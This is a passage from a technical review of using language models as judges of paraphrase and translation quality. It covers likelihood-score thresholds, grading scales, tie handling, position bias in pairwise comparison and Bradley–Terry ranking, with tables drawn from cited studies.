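The choice of question mattered most on revision. The paraphrase question asks whether the new paragraph means the same as the old one, so a revision that ignores the instruction and changes almost nothing could score very highly. Asking about the instruction instead raised accuracy by 9 points. On Nile, where the task is equivalence, the general paraphrase question worked slightly better for ranking translations than the question about network policies.

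An ordering is also useful when there are no preferences to predict. Suppose a translation team can check only 5% of its output by hand, and the judge rejects 20%. The team can use the scores to choose which rejected translations to check first, which it can't do from the verdicts alone. Gulati and Wunder studied this problem with models judging answers to maths questions. They describe the printed verdict as a one-bit version of the score that discards most of its ranking information.

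They also found that the probabilities leave out some of what the model computed. They trained a classifier on the model's internal activations at the point where it gives its verdict. Across six tests with a 5% review budget, the classifier caught 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points more of the errors than the probability of "yes" did, with a median of 7.4. The classifier needs labelled answers and access to the model's internals, and it did worse when they moved it to a different dataset and setup.

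### Is zero a natural threshold?

At a score of zero, the model gives "yes" and "no" equal probability. Human raters may place the boundary between equivalent and non-equivalent texts at a different score, and in the 2025 experiments the best threshold depended heavily on the prompt.

Without worked examples, the best threshold for PAWS was 22.84, at which "Yes" is about 8 billion times as likely as "No". With a threshold of zero, the judge accepted 97% of the paraphrases, but half of the pairs it accepted were not paraphrases. Its accuracy was 0.56, no better than if it had always answered "No". Adding the six examples lowered the average score of PAWS paraphrases from 22 to 9, and that of non-paraphrases from 13 to −4. Zero became a good threshold because it now fell between the two averages. A different set of examples might have led to a different best threshold.

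On the French pairs, the best threshold for Phi-4 was well below zero:

| Threshold | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| −7.63 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.63 |

A threshold of −7.63 accepts pairs even when "No" is about 2,000 times as likely as "Yes". By the published figures, lowering the threshold from 0 to −7.63 let in roughly 350 more pairs, of which about 150 (43%) were labelled as paraphrases. If the scores were reliable probabilities, the chance of a paraphrase would fall from 50% at a score of 0 to 0.05% at −7.63, so an average of 43% would require nearly all the added pairs to score just below 0. More likely, the model gave "No" far too high a probability, at least judged by these labels, some of which are odd.

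Fitting the threshold to F1 explains only a small part of the shift. F1 is twice the number of true positives, divided by the number of accepted pairs plus the number of real paraphrases. Accepting one more pair adds 1 to the denominator, and adds 2 to the numerator if the pair is a paraphrase. This raises F1 on average only if the pair's chance of being a paraphrase is more than half the current F1. For an F1 of 0.63, the cutoff is a chance of about 0.32, so reliable probabilities would put the threshold at about −0.8.

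Lemesle and colleagues repeated the French test with 14 other models and the original English prompt, and the best thresholds ranged from −13.04 to 0.23. They still call the difference between using zero and using the best threshold minimal, which is fair for many models because F1 changes slowly over a wide range of scores. Qwen2.5-7B had the threshold of −13.04, yet using zero only lowered its F1 from 0.59 to 0.57. The difference was larger for Command R, whose F1 was 0.39 at zero and 0.57 at its best threshold. On Nile, Phi-4 scored 0.73 at zero and 0.85 at its best threshold with the paraphrase question, but 0.85 at both with the question about network policies.

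Research on search engines supports this. *System One models Are Not Better Rerankers* (2026) tested models that estimate the probability that a passage is relevant to a query. A small change in the question's wording changed the accuracy of those probabilities severalfold. Correcting the probabilities afterwards worked only when the definition of relevance and the share of relevant passages were the same as in the data used to fit the correction.

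Zero is therefore a reasonable default threshold for someone with no labelled pairs, provided the prompt states the standard clearly. Someone with a small labelled sample would do better to choose the threshold from the data. Being able to adjust the threshold this way is the score's main advantage over a plain yes/no judge, which can be made stricter or more lenient only by rewording the prompt through trial and error.

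### Order, access and reasoning

Swapping the two sentences changes the prompt, so it can change the score. In the 2026 study, Lemesle and colleagues checked whether two English translations of the same Nile rule counted as paraphrases in both orders. In 56 of 430 cases, the pair failed in at least one order. The two versions of the guests-and-files rule quoted earlier were one such pair. The paper doesn't report how many of the 56 pairs failed in only one order, so the judge may have rejected some in both orders as too different.

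Order can affect other similarity ratings too. In *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models* (2024), models rated how similar pairs of countries were, and some ratings changed significantly with the order, as people's ratings do. For paraphrase, where order shouldn't matter, a user can average the scores from both orders or require both to pass. For translation, the source can always go first.

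The score also requires the token probabilities. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read them, but companies that host models may not provide them. OpenAI's reference page, *Create chat completion*, warns that support for parameters varies by model, particularly for newer reasoning models. In a post on the company's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". Another user, in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, got the probabilities with reasoning switched off, but received an empty list after requiring the answer in a fixed JSON structure. These are individual reports about particular versions, and access may have changed since. A service that does return probabilities may list only the most likely tokens. Gulati and Wunder mention one with a limit of 20. If "Yes" is not listed, the user knows only that the score is very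 low.

Reasoning creates a different problem. If a model first writes an argument that ends "so the two sentences differ", it will almost certainly answer "No", and the probability of "No" mostly reflects that last line. *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking* (2025) describes this effect in search. Once the reasoning had concluded that a passage was relevant, the model almost always gave it a very high probability, so the probabilities could hardly be used to rank the relevant passages.

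In *Beyond Polarization*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to label each passage "True" or "False", write its reasoning, and then repeat the label. On one benchmark, ranking passages by its probabilities at the first label scored 72.7 out of 100, and ranking by those at the second scored 68.2, even though the printed labels were the same. In a separate experiment, reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning classified passages about as accurately as models that answered directly, but ranked them slightly worse. Among trained models of up to 32 billion parameters, the largest size tested, direct scoring nearly always ranked passages better. Without that training, some smaller models ranked better when they reasoned first.

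It is less clear whether this happens with paraphrases. In the 2025 experiments, letting Mistral answer freely before the one-word summary gave a best accuracy of 0.76 on the mixed set, against 0.77 for the direct question. But accuracy measures classification, and the loss in search was in ranking. A reasoning model can also be scored without letting it reason, though this leaves out the ability it was trained for. Scored this way, QwQ-32B, one of the 14 models in the French test, reached an F1 of 0.58 at a threshold of zero, and its best threshold was −0.13.

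### Does the method keep up with stronger models?

*Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the probability of "yes" might not serve as a grade. The study compared two ways of getting answers to multiple-choice questions from 95 models. One was to ask the question. The other was to turn each option into a statement, such as "The capital of France is Lyon", and pick the statement to which the model gave the highest probability. Small models often did better when the statements were ranked. As models grew, asking improved sharply and overtook ranking, which improved only slowly.

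The likelihood score in ParaPLUIE measures the probability of an answer to a question, not of the candidate sentence itself. In the pharmacy example, ranking the sentences by their own probability would favor whichever sounded more typical, which could well be "The pharmacy is open until noon on Saturdays." Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating the Evaluator* that the probability of a text can be a useful sign of how well it is written. On criteria such as fluency, it had a correlation of 0.51 with human ratings, compared with 0.44 for prompted scores. But a mistranslation can also be fluent, so a high probability doesn't establish that the meaning is correct.

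Bondielli and colleagues also ran a control much closer to ParaPLUIE. They gave 51 models the question and all its options, then measured the probability of each option as the answer. Accuracy rose with model size about as fast as it did for written answers, with no significant difference between the slopes (p = 0.58). Their main result is therefore no reason to expect the likelihood score to fall behind as models improve. But the control is only weak evidence that the score will keep up, because it used multiple-choice questions, its largest model had 67 billion parameters, and the study left out reasoning models.

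## What does a graded score add, and which scale works best?

The likelihood score turns a yes/no question into a scale by measuring how strongly the model favors one answer. For a graded score, the judge writes a number, so the method works even when a provider hides the token probabilities. The number can also indicate how much of the meaning survives, which the likelihood score does not measure.

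A model produces a grade the same way it produces a "Yes" or "No", by choosing among tokens such as "1" and "2" according to their probabilities. This process doesn't ensure that the model uses the numbers evenly or that an 80 means the same thing for every sentence. The prompt can ask for reasoning before or after the number. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a benchmark of how well models handle 30 languages, has its judges write the grade before a short explanation, so the explanation can't affect the grade.

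### What do labels on the scale do?

Labels tell the judge what some or all of the numbers mean. The main prompt of GEMBA, one of the first methods for grading translations with GPT models, labels only the two ends of a 0–100 scale. Kocmi and Federmann (2023), in *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality*, defined 0 as no meaning preserved and 100 as perfect meaning and grammar. The model has to infer what a 60 means. The top label also requires perfect grammar, so a clumsy translation that keeps all the meaning has no obvious place on the scale.

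The M-GATE prompt labels all five points of a 1–5 scale and asks only about meaning. Here are its labels in shortened form, with sentences about the pharmacy that seem to fit them:

| Grade | Label | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Key meaning fully preserved, whatever the wording | On Saturdays the pharmacy opens at midday. |
| 4 | Mostly preserved, minor loss of detail or nuance | The pharmacy opens around noon on Saturdays. |
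| 3 | Core present, but a substantive part lost or altered | The pharmacy opens late on Saturdays. |
| 2 | A substantial part missing or wrong | The pharmacy is open until noon on Saturdays. |
| 1 | Key meaning substantially absent | The pharmacy sells umbrellas. |

Some raters would still give "open until noon" a 1. To reduce such doubts, Burkert and colleagues wrote a target meaning for nearly every source sentence and gave a reversed meaning a 1. In one example, a speaker denies accusing a man of lying but says that his figures don't match the documents. A version that keeps the denial but loses the hint of dishonesty gets a 3.

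Badly chosen labels could make a judge worse. Sindhujan, Kanojia and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Struggle*, put a description of five score bands into a 0–100 prompt. Their band from 71 to 90 is for translations that are clear and intelligible, with every keyword present and only minor non-grammatical issues. "The pharmacy is open until noon on Saturdays" is clear and has all the keywords, so a judge that went by the band descriptions might give it 85. (The prompt does go on to name adequacy as one of two criteria.)

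The effect of the bands also depended on the model. Compared with GEMBA's plain prompt, the bands raised the correlation with human scores for five of eight language pairs with OpenChat-3.5, the best of the four small models in the study, but lowered it for all eight with Gemma 7B.

Recent models seem to make better use of such guidance. Besides the answer-matching test described earlier, Vaugrante and Hagendorff had their ten judges rate how toxic a sentence was on a seven-point scale. The average error fell from 0.68 with a minimal prompt to 0.50 with a long prompt that explained the points on the scale. For sentiment, where people agree more, it fell only from 0.39 to 0.36. The long prompt also had more worked examples and a procedure to follow, so the explanations of the scale may account for only part of the improvement.

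### Why do scores bunch together?

Kocmi and Federmann tried four prompts for GEMBA. Two of them asked for a number from 0 to 100, one modelled on direct assessment and one on a method called scalar quality metrics, which also describes points between the ends. The others asked for one to five stars or for one of five named quality classes. GPT-4 graded the translations from the 2022 WMT contest sentence by sentence, and the researchers averaged the grades for each translation system. They then counted how many pairs of systems came out in the same order as in expert MQM scores:

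| Prompt | With a human reference | Without a reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0–100, direct assessment | 89.8% | 87.6% |
| 0–100, scalar quality | 88.7% | 89.1% |
| One to five stars | 91.2% | 89.1% |
| Five named classes | 89.1% | 91.2% |

All eight results beat the 85.0% of MetricX XXL, the trained metric that won that year's contest, and the 70.8% of BLEU. Kocmi and Federmann call the direct-assessment prompt the best, though the star-rating and named-class prompts produced the highest figures. The differences are too small to rank the prompts, since the gap between 89.8% and 91.2% is four of the 274 system pairs. The format mattered more for some weaker models. Without a reference, GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 87.6% with the scalar quality prompt and 62.0% with the named classes.

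GPT-4 was less impressive on single sentences. With the direct-assessment prompt and a reference, its Kendall correlations with the human scores were 0.36 for English–German, 0.36 for English–Russian and 0.38 for Chinese–English. The correlations for MetricX XXL were 0.36, 0.42 and 0.43.

Ties are a likely reason. Although the prompt offered 101 whole numbers, and described the scale as continuous, GPT-4 used very few of them:

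| Score | With a reference | Without a reference |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.6% | 14.1% |
| 95 | 53.3% | 60.6% |
| 90 | 21.3% | 13.0% |
| 85 | 4.4% | 2.7% |
| 80 | 6.3% | 4.5% |
| Everything else | 6.1% | 5.1% |

Almost all the scores were multiples of five, probably because people usually write marks out of 100 that way and the model learned from their texts. Some of the bunching is correct, since the translations were good and two error-free translations should tie. But in many pairs where both translations scored 95, one must be slightly better, and the scores don't show which.

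Averages can still separate two systems that often tie on individual sentences. Suppose one system gets a 95 on 70% of its sentences and an 80 on the rest, while another gets a 95 on 60% and an 80 on the rest. If the grades are independent, the two systems tie on 54% of the sentences. Their averages are 90.5 and 89.0, however, and over 2,000 sentences that gap is fairly dependable.

A shorter scale makes the problem worse, as the Likert judges' frequent ties on the scientific revisions showed. Burkert and colleagues had the same problem on their 1–5 scale, where the average grades of four strong models all fell between 4.4 and 4.6. In response, they replaced 22 easy sentences with harder ones and used the 50 lowest-scoring sentences for their main results, which widened the range of the four averages to 3.96–4.22.

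GEMBA's results come from older models, but two studies discussed below, from 2025 and 2026, still use or adapt its main prompt. For detailed evaluation, much of the field has moved to prompts in which the model first marks errors and the score is based on those errors. The same team's GEMBA-MQM, from later in 2023, was an early example, and the error-span prompts that Popov and colleagues compared in 2026 are more recent ones. If the model finds the errors, these scores can distinguish two translations that would otherwise both have received a 95.

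### Averaging over the possible grades

There is another way to break ties, which leaves the prompt alone and uses the probabilities behind the printed grade. G-Eval, the 2023 method that served as a baseline for the checklists described earlier, made it well known. The score is the average of all the possible grades, each weighted by its probability:

score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + 3 × p(3) + 4 × p(4) + 5 × p(5)

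Suppose a judge prints a 4 for two candidates, with these probabilities behind the grades:

| Candidate | p(1) | p(2) | p(3) | p(4) | p(5) | Printed grade | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On Saturdays the pharmacy opens at midday. | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 4 | 4.40 |
| The pharmacy opens late on Saturdays. | 0 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 4 | 3.50 |

Both candidates get the same printed grade, but for the first, the judge gave 5 almost as much probability as the printed grade, and for the second, it put more probability on 3 than on 5. The weighted score keeps that difference. If the model puts some probability on tokens other than the five grades, the five grade probabilities need to be divided by their sum before the weighted score is computed.

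Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that taking the average of the judge's distribution over scores gave better judgements than taking the most likely score, whether the judge graded single texts or compared them. They also found that asking the judge to reason first often narrowed the distribution and made the results worse. In the search experiments described earlier, reasoning similarly pushed the probability of relevance to an extreme.

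The average doesn't show how a judge's probability is spread across the scores. If a judge splits its probability equally between 1 and 3 for "open until noon", the average is 2, the same as if it had put all its probability on 2. The first case might deserve a human check, but only the full distribution can distinguish it from the second.

The method is also simpler on a short scale because each grade from 1 to 5 is a single token. Some models split "95" into "9" and "5", so the probability of that score is the product of two token probabilities. Where a provider hides the probabilities, a user can ask the same question many times with random sampling and average the answers. G-Eval did this with GPT-4, drawing 20 answers per item, which costs far more than drawing one.

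### Does the range of the scale matter?

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared three ranges directly: 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They drew 25 items from each of six benchmarks, 150 in all. Twelve graduate students scored every item on every scale, in random order, and so did six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning switched off. Both groups could use fractions on all three scales. The team averaged the people's scores and the models' scores for each item, then measured how well the averages agreed with the intraclass correlation for absolute agreement:

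| Material | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 items | **0.853** | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | 0.905 | 0.878 | **0.928** |
| Toxicity (ToxiGen) | **0.862** | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Moral choices (MoralChoice) | **0.891** | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Summaries (SummEval) | **0.582** | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | **0.565** | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Chatbot answers (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | **0.570** | 0.470 |

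Li and colleagues conclude that agreement between people and models is highest on the 0–5 scale, which is true of the pooled data. But on STS-B, the only benchmark about equivalence of meaning, agreement was highest on the 0–100 scale. People and models rate how similar two sentences are in this benchmark, and the average gap between their ratings was also smallest on the 0–100 scale, at 8.7% of the range, compared with 10.2% for 0–5 and 11.4% for 0–10.

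Both wins are weak evidence. With 25 items, a correlation of 0.93 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.84 to 0.97, which easily includes the results for the other two scales. The pooled lead of 0–5 over 0–100 is only 0.013, and 0–5 was ahead for three models, level for one and behind for two.

The poor result for 0–10 is clearer, but it may be due more to the people than to the models. Agreement among the six models was slightly higher on 0–10 than on 0–5. Agreement among the six women was almost the same on both scales, but among the six men it fell from 0.904 on 0–5 to 0.836 on 0–10. The models' agreement with the men also fell by 0.088, while their agreement with the women fell by only 0.026. With a different group of students, 0–10 might not have performed poorly.

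For sentence similarity, the range of the scale hardly seems to matter. The intraclass correlation between each model's own scores on the three scales averaged about 0.94 for STS-B. For chatbot answers it averaged 0.74, and only 0.48 for Mistral 7B, so changing the scale can change a model's verdict on vaguer questions.

### Why another study favored finer scales

Vaugrante and Hagendorff got a different result from their rating tasks. They used about 500 sentences each for sentiment and toxicity, all written by a model. Ten people rated each sentence for sentiment and fifteen for toxicity, always from 1 to 7. Ten judge models then rated the sentences on four scales with three levels of prompt detail, and the researchers converted every grade to the 1–7 range. These are the average distances from the mean human rating:

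| Scale given to the judge | Sentiment | Toxicity | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7, whole numbers | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| −3 to 3, whole numbers | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| 0 to 1, decimals | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 0 to 100, whole numbers | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.43 |

The two finer scales had an average error of 0.44, and the two coarser ones 0.55. Part of that gap comes from the scale centered on zero, which was a poor choice for toxicity. A harmless sentence should get −3 on that scale, but a judge that takes 0 to mean "neutral" grades it too high, so it looks moderately toxic after conversion. Longer prompts reduced this error.

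Rounding could explain most of the remaining gap. The human label for a sentence is an average, such as 3.4, and a judge restricted to whole numbers from 1 to 7 can't come closer than 3. Suppose the errors on the finer scales follow a bell curve, and rounding to whole numbers adds an independent error of up to half a point. By a rough calculation, the average error should then rise from about 0.33 to 0.40 for sentiment and from 0.55 to 0.60 for toxicity. The measured errors on the 1–7 scale were 0.41 and 0.61. The judges may therefore have assessed the sentences equally well on both kinds of scale, but could only report the results less precisely on the 1–7 scale.

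This would explain much of the conflict with Li and colleagues. They let every rater use fractions, so a judge on their 0–5 scale could answer 3.4. They also averaged the scores of six models before measuring the error, which smooths out rounding even if a model uses only whole numbers. A finer scale could add much less under those conditions.

Subject matter alone can't explain the disagreement, since both studies included toxicity and got opposite results. But the studies also used different measures and human labels. Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared every scale with the same human ratings, while Li and colleagues had people change scales along with the models, so Li and colleagues' figures also reflect how people handle each scale.

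Their main measure, the intraclass correlation, also depends on how much the items differ. On the 0–5 scale, the models' average scores differed from people's by 8.5% of the range for chatbot answers and 10.2% for sentence similarity. But the correlation was lower for the answers (0.517) than for the sentences (0.905), presumably because the answers varied less in quality, so small errors could change their order. Which scale does better can also depend on the measure. On SummEval, the correlation was higher on the 0–5 scale, but the average gap was smaller on 0–100.

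Both effects are small. Going from whole numbers on a 1–7 scale to 0–100 reduced the error by about 1.3% of the range, and going from 0–100 to 0–5 in the other study reduced it by 0.4%. For fine distinctions, it is worth letting the judge use decimals or a long scale, but the choice between 0–5 and 0–100 itself is unlikely to matter much. The scale can matter more when comparing particular models. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked among the top three of the ten judges for sentiment on the seven-point scales, but between eighth and tenth on 0–100.

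### How often do a judge and a person give the same grade?

M-GATE gives recent figures for grades of meaning. A model translates an English sentence into another language and then, in a separate request, back into English. Three small judge models (GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) compare the result with the original. To check the judges, Burkert and colleagues had three professional linguists grade 300 of these round trips with the same instructions and the same 1–5 scale:

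| Two raters | Same grade | Within one point |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 46–53% | 78–82% |
| A judge and a person | 37–50% | 72–82% |
| Two judges | 57–61% | 89–95% |

A judge agreed with a person a little less often than two people agreed with each other. The within-one-point rates are less impressive than they look, because two raters picking among the five grades uniformly at random would be within one point 52% of the time and match exactly 20% of the time. But the sample was harder than ordinary use, because the team chose equal numbers of round trips from four bands of quality, while most real round trips score near the top.

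The LLM judges agreed with each other much more than with people. They may share tendencies that people don't have, so a second judge's approval is weaker evidence than a second person's.

People disagreed most about the middle grades. Two linguists gave the same grade about two thirds of the time when the judges' average was below 2 or at least 4, but only about 35% of the time when it was in between. Recognizing that a meaning is intact or gone is easier than deciding whether the lost part was minor or substantive, even when every point on the scale has a label.

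Averaging the grades helped. The mean of the three judges had a correlation of 0.78 with the mean of the three people, and the two means differed by 0.69 points on average. The judges were stricter by 0.21 points, which matters to anyone who accepts every translation with a grade of at least 4.

### Languages with little training data

The M-GATE judges did about as well on Dzongkha and Tigrinya as on German and Japanese. The correlation between the two panels was 0.80 for languages with plentiful training data, 0.77 for the middle group and 0.78 for those with the least. But the judges saw only English, because Burkert and colleagues didn't want to ask a judge about a language it handles poorly. The figures therefore don't show that a model can grade a Dzongkha translation by reading it.

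Sindhujan and colleagues tested that harder task with scores from 0 to 100. Their judges read the source and the translation, without a reference, in eight language pairs with few resources. With the best prompt that included no scored examples, OpenChat-3.5 had these Spearman correlations with the average human score:

| Translation into English | Correlation | Translation from English | Correlation |
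|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian | 0.62 | Tamil | 0.36 |
| Nepali | 0.49 | Marathi | 0.28 |
| Sinhala | 0.44 | Hindi | 0.25 |
| | | Gujarati | 0.25 |
| | | Telugu | 0.15 |

The judge did better when grading translations into English, though the two columns cover different languages. Adding a few scored examples to the prompt slightly improved the best result for five pairs. Smaller metrics trained on human scores did far better on most pairs, reaching 0.86 for Estonian and 0.64 for Tamil. All the LLM judges in this study were models from 2023 and early 2024 with at most 13 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence of how well the best current models would do.

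### Idioms and literal translations

A round trip can also hide an error that a direct judge might catch. If a model translates "That name doesn't ring a bell" into Spanish word for word, the result makes no sense to a Spanish reader, but translating it back word for word restores the original sentence, which earns a perfect 5. Burkert and colleagues acknowledge that translating a poor translation back can reproduce the original text.

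In *The Lay of the Land in Idiom-Translation Quality Estimation*, Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden (2026) tested whether direct judges catch such errors. They collected 163 English sentences with idioms, each with a literal and an idiomatic translation into one of nine languages. For the bell sentence, the literal Spanish is "Ese nombre no toca una campana" and the idiomatic Spanish is "Ese nombre no me suena". They also joined sentences into longer texts. Ten LLMs then scored the translations from 0 to 100 with a prompt like GEMBA's.

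Many of the judges wrongly scored literal translations above idiomatic ones. Averaged over all the texts, OLMo 3 32B did this in seven of the nine languages, and Qwen3 32B did it in Arabic and Greek. Only Gemma 4 31B scored the idiomatic translations clearly higher in all nine languages. With reasoning on, its average score for the literal translations was between 28% and 49% of its average for the idiomatic ones, depending on the language.

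To test whether intermediate grades mean anything, the team also made four versions of each three-sentence text, with zero, one, two or three of the sentences translated literally. Gemma 4 31B usually put the four versions in the right order, with an average Kendall correlation between 0.72 in Greek and nearly 1 in Turkish. The smallest Qwen3 model, with reasoning off, instead gave all four versions of each text the same score in Arabic, Greek and Spanish.

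Marmonier and colleagues didn't collect human scores, so their results show whether a judge ranks translations in the right order, but not whether a person would also give an 80 where the judge does. The results do show that a judge can share a weakness with BLEU. A model that doesn't recognize an idiom has no basis for marking down a word-for-word translation of it, whatever scale it uses.

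## When does showing two candidates together help?

The main argument for pairwise prompts is that the second candidate gives the judge information about the first. For example, a judge that misses an idiom when it sees only the literal translation may recognize it if the same prompt also contains the idiomatic one. Marmonier and colleagues asked for separate scores, so their study doesn't show whether this works.

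Seeing both candidates should also help the judge notice small differences. A judge that sees "The pharmacy opens around noon on Saturdays" alone may well give it a 95, the same as "On Saturdays the pharmacy opens at midday". When the two appear together, "around" stands out as the only real difference. The judge also doesn't need a stable scale, because it can be lenient one day and strict the next and still pick the same winner.

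A drawback of pairwise comparison is that the better of two bad translations still wins. The choice can also depend on factors unrelated to quality, such as which candidate comes first in the prompt.

### Does the order of the candidates matter?

Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *FiRE*, tested this on translations from English and Russian into Chinese. For each direction, three annotators compared about 1,600 pairs of translations, marking one as better or both as equal. They rated faithfulness (close to adequacy), fluency, consistency of style and overall quality separately. Seven LLM judges then answered the same questions with "A", "B" or "E" for equal.

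When the researchers swapped the two English–Chinese candidates, the judges kept the same verdict only 66% of the time for faithfulness and style, and 67% for fluency. A judge choosing randomly between A and B would do so 50% of the time. The judges also favoured different positions. On style, GPT-4o chose the first candidate 70% of the time, while Qwen2.5-72B chose the second 64% of the time. Consistency alone can also make a judge look better than it is, since one that always answered "equal" would be perfectly consistent. Gemini 2.0 Flash reached 72% consistency on faithfulness, but 65% of its answers were "equal".

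Testing in only one order can therefore give a misleading figure. DeepSeek-R1 agreed with the annotators on faithfulness in 64.8% of the pairs with a human winner, but in only 59.2% when the two translations were swapped. The human labels had not changed, so the original order probably put the translation the annotators preferred more often in the position the judge favors. The average of the two figures, 62.0%, is a fairer estimate.

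The usual remedy for position bias is to ask in both orders and accept a winner only if the answers match. Gao and colleagues tried this with overall decisions, which they built from the judge's three separate verdicts by majority, with faithfulness as the first tiebreaker. DeepSeek-R1's decisions were right 65.3% of the time in one order and 65.9% in the other, but only 54.1% of the time when both orders had to agree. If a mismatch counts as a tie, it is always an error here, because the test left out pairs that people rated as equal. The decisions matched in 76.5% of pairs and were right in about 71% of those. In the remaining pairs, each order was right about half the time, as expected if one order gives A and the other gives B. Swapping therefore shows which answers to distrust, but it can't correct them.

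Sproat, Zhao and Jones (2025), in *TransEvalnia*, tried to reduce the bias by changing what the judge reads before it chooses. They compared three procedures:

- In the one-step version, the judge sees all the translations, evaluates them and picks the best in a single answer.
- In the two-step version, it evaluates each translation in a separate prompt, then sees the translations with their evaluations and picks.
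- In the three-step version, the software also interleaves the evaluations before the final choice, so that the comments on A's accuracy stand next to those on B's accuracy, then the comments on terminology, and so on.

The two-step version was less sensitive to order than the one-step version, and interleaving generally worked best. When asked to choose without any evaluation, the judge agreed well with people but had the worst position bias. The team also had the judge score each translation separately from 1 to 5 and compared the averages. This eliminated order effects but was weaker overall at picking the better translation.

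A developer who trains a model to compare translations can also train it to give consistent answers when their order is swapped. *PEAR* (2026) introduces a small trained metric, not a prompted LLM, that reads the source and two translations together and predicts the difference between the translations' human scores. If it rates A above B by 4 points, it should give −4 when the two are swapped. Training therefore penalizes the square of the sum of the two predictions, which is zero only when they cancel out. This seems to have worked, since averaging the predictions from both orders barely changed the metric's agreement with people.

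### Why a tie option may not be enough

The *FiRE* prompt tells the judge that it can answer "E", but most of the judges seldom do so when people would. GPT-4o recognized just 2% of the English–Chinese pairs that the annotators had rated as equally fluent. Faithfulness produced more "equal" answers, though the judges differed widely. The table shows agreement on faithfulness for the Russian–Chinese pairs. The last column combines the published figures for the 727 pairs with a human winner and the 864 that people rated as equal:

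| Judge | Pairs with a human winner | Pairs people rated equal | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.5% | 10.3% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 69.5% | 22.1% | 44% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 41.9% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56.9% | 63.9% | 61% |
| Always "equal" | 0% | 100% | 54% |

DeepSeek-R1 is the best of the seven judges at picking the translation people preferred, but it ranks last when pairs that people rated equal are also counted. On English–Chinese, where only a third of the pairs were equal, all seven judges score between 48% and 52% over all pairs. Gao and colleagues report their main results on pairs with a human winner. This suits someone who has to publish one of two translations, since either will do if they are equal. It is less suitable for a researcher testing whether a new system has changed anything, because a judge that nearly always picks a winner will report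 differences that people don't see. Over many sentences, these differences may cancel out if the judge has no consistent bias towards either system.

The same weakness made the pairwise choices worse on the Nile translations. Gao and colleagues suspect that models draw too many distinctions because they are often trained to identify the best option. They suggest training models on tied pairs or prompting them explicitly about similarity.

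### What if the choices go round in a circle?

With more than two candidates, someone has to combine the choices into a ranking, and the choices may not fit together. Take three of the earlier candidates:

> A: On Saturdays the pharmacy opens at midday.
>
> D: The pharmacy opens at noon at weekends.
>
> B: The pharmacy is open until noon on Saturdays.

Suppose the judge prefers A to D, D to B, and B to A. No ranking agrees with all three choices. Researchers call such a judge non-transitive. Scoring each candidate separately can't produce this pattern, because if A scores higher than D and D scores higher than B, then A also scores higher than B.

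Position bias alone can cause a cycle. If the prompts list the pairs as A–D, D–B and B–A, a judge that always picks the first candidate will prefer A to D, D to B and B to A. Repeating the prompts with each pair swapped reverses all three answers, so each candidate ends up with one win against each rival. This removes the cycle but doesn't show which candidate is best.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a judge's preferences among three models' answers to a chat instruction were inconsistent, after averaging over both orders of each pair. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, preferences were inconsistent for 4% of the instructions when the three models differed clearly in ability, and for 8% when they were similar. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the share was 21% to 23% whichever models it compared. Random choices would produce a cycle 25%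 of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was close to guessing. Position bias explained only part of the inconsistency.

Wang, Zhang and Choi likewise found fewer inconsistencies with GPT-4o than with Llama 3.1 8B. They also found that asking the judge to reason before choosing made its choices more accurate but less transitive, so more consistent choices aren't necessarily more correct.

These figures come from chat, where one answer can be shorter, another better informed and a third more polite, and a judge may weigh these qualities differently from pair to pair. A judge that compares only meaning has fewer reasons to change its standard, but it could still do so if one translation omits a detail, another adds one and a third gets a tense wrong.

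### From choices to a ranking

The simplest ranking counts wins. The Bradley–Terry model, which many studies use instead, gives each candidate i a strength θᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ)

Software then searches for the strengths that make the observed results most probable. Suppose a judge whose answers vary a little compares each pair of pharmacy candidates 30 times, 15 in each order:

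| Pair | Result | Share won by the first |
|---|---|---|
| A against D | 20–10 | 2/3 |
| D against B | 20–10 | 2/3 |
| A against B | 24–6 | 4/5 |

The values of e^θ that fit are 4 for A, 2 for D and 1 for B. With these values, A beats D with probability 4/(4 + 2), or 2/3, and beats B with probability 4/(4 + 1), or 4/5, which matches the table exactly. The strengths θ are the natural logarithms of these values, which are 1.39, 0.69 and 0.

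The model is most useful when some comparisons are missing. If the judge had never compared A with B, the model could still predict from the other two results that A wins four times out of five. A win over a strong candidate also raises the score more than a win over a weak one.

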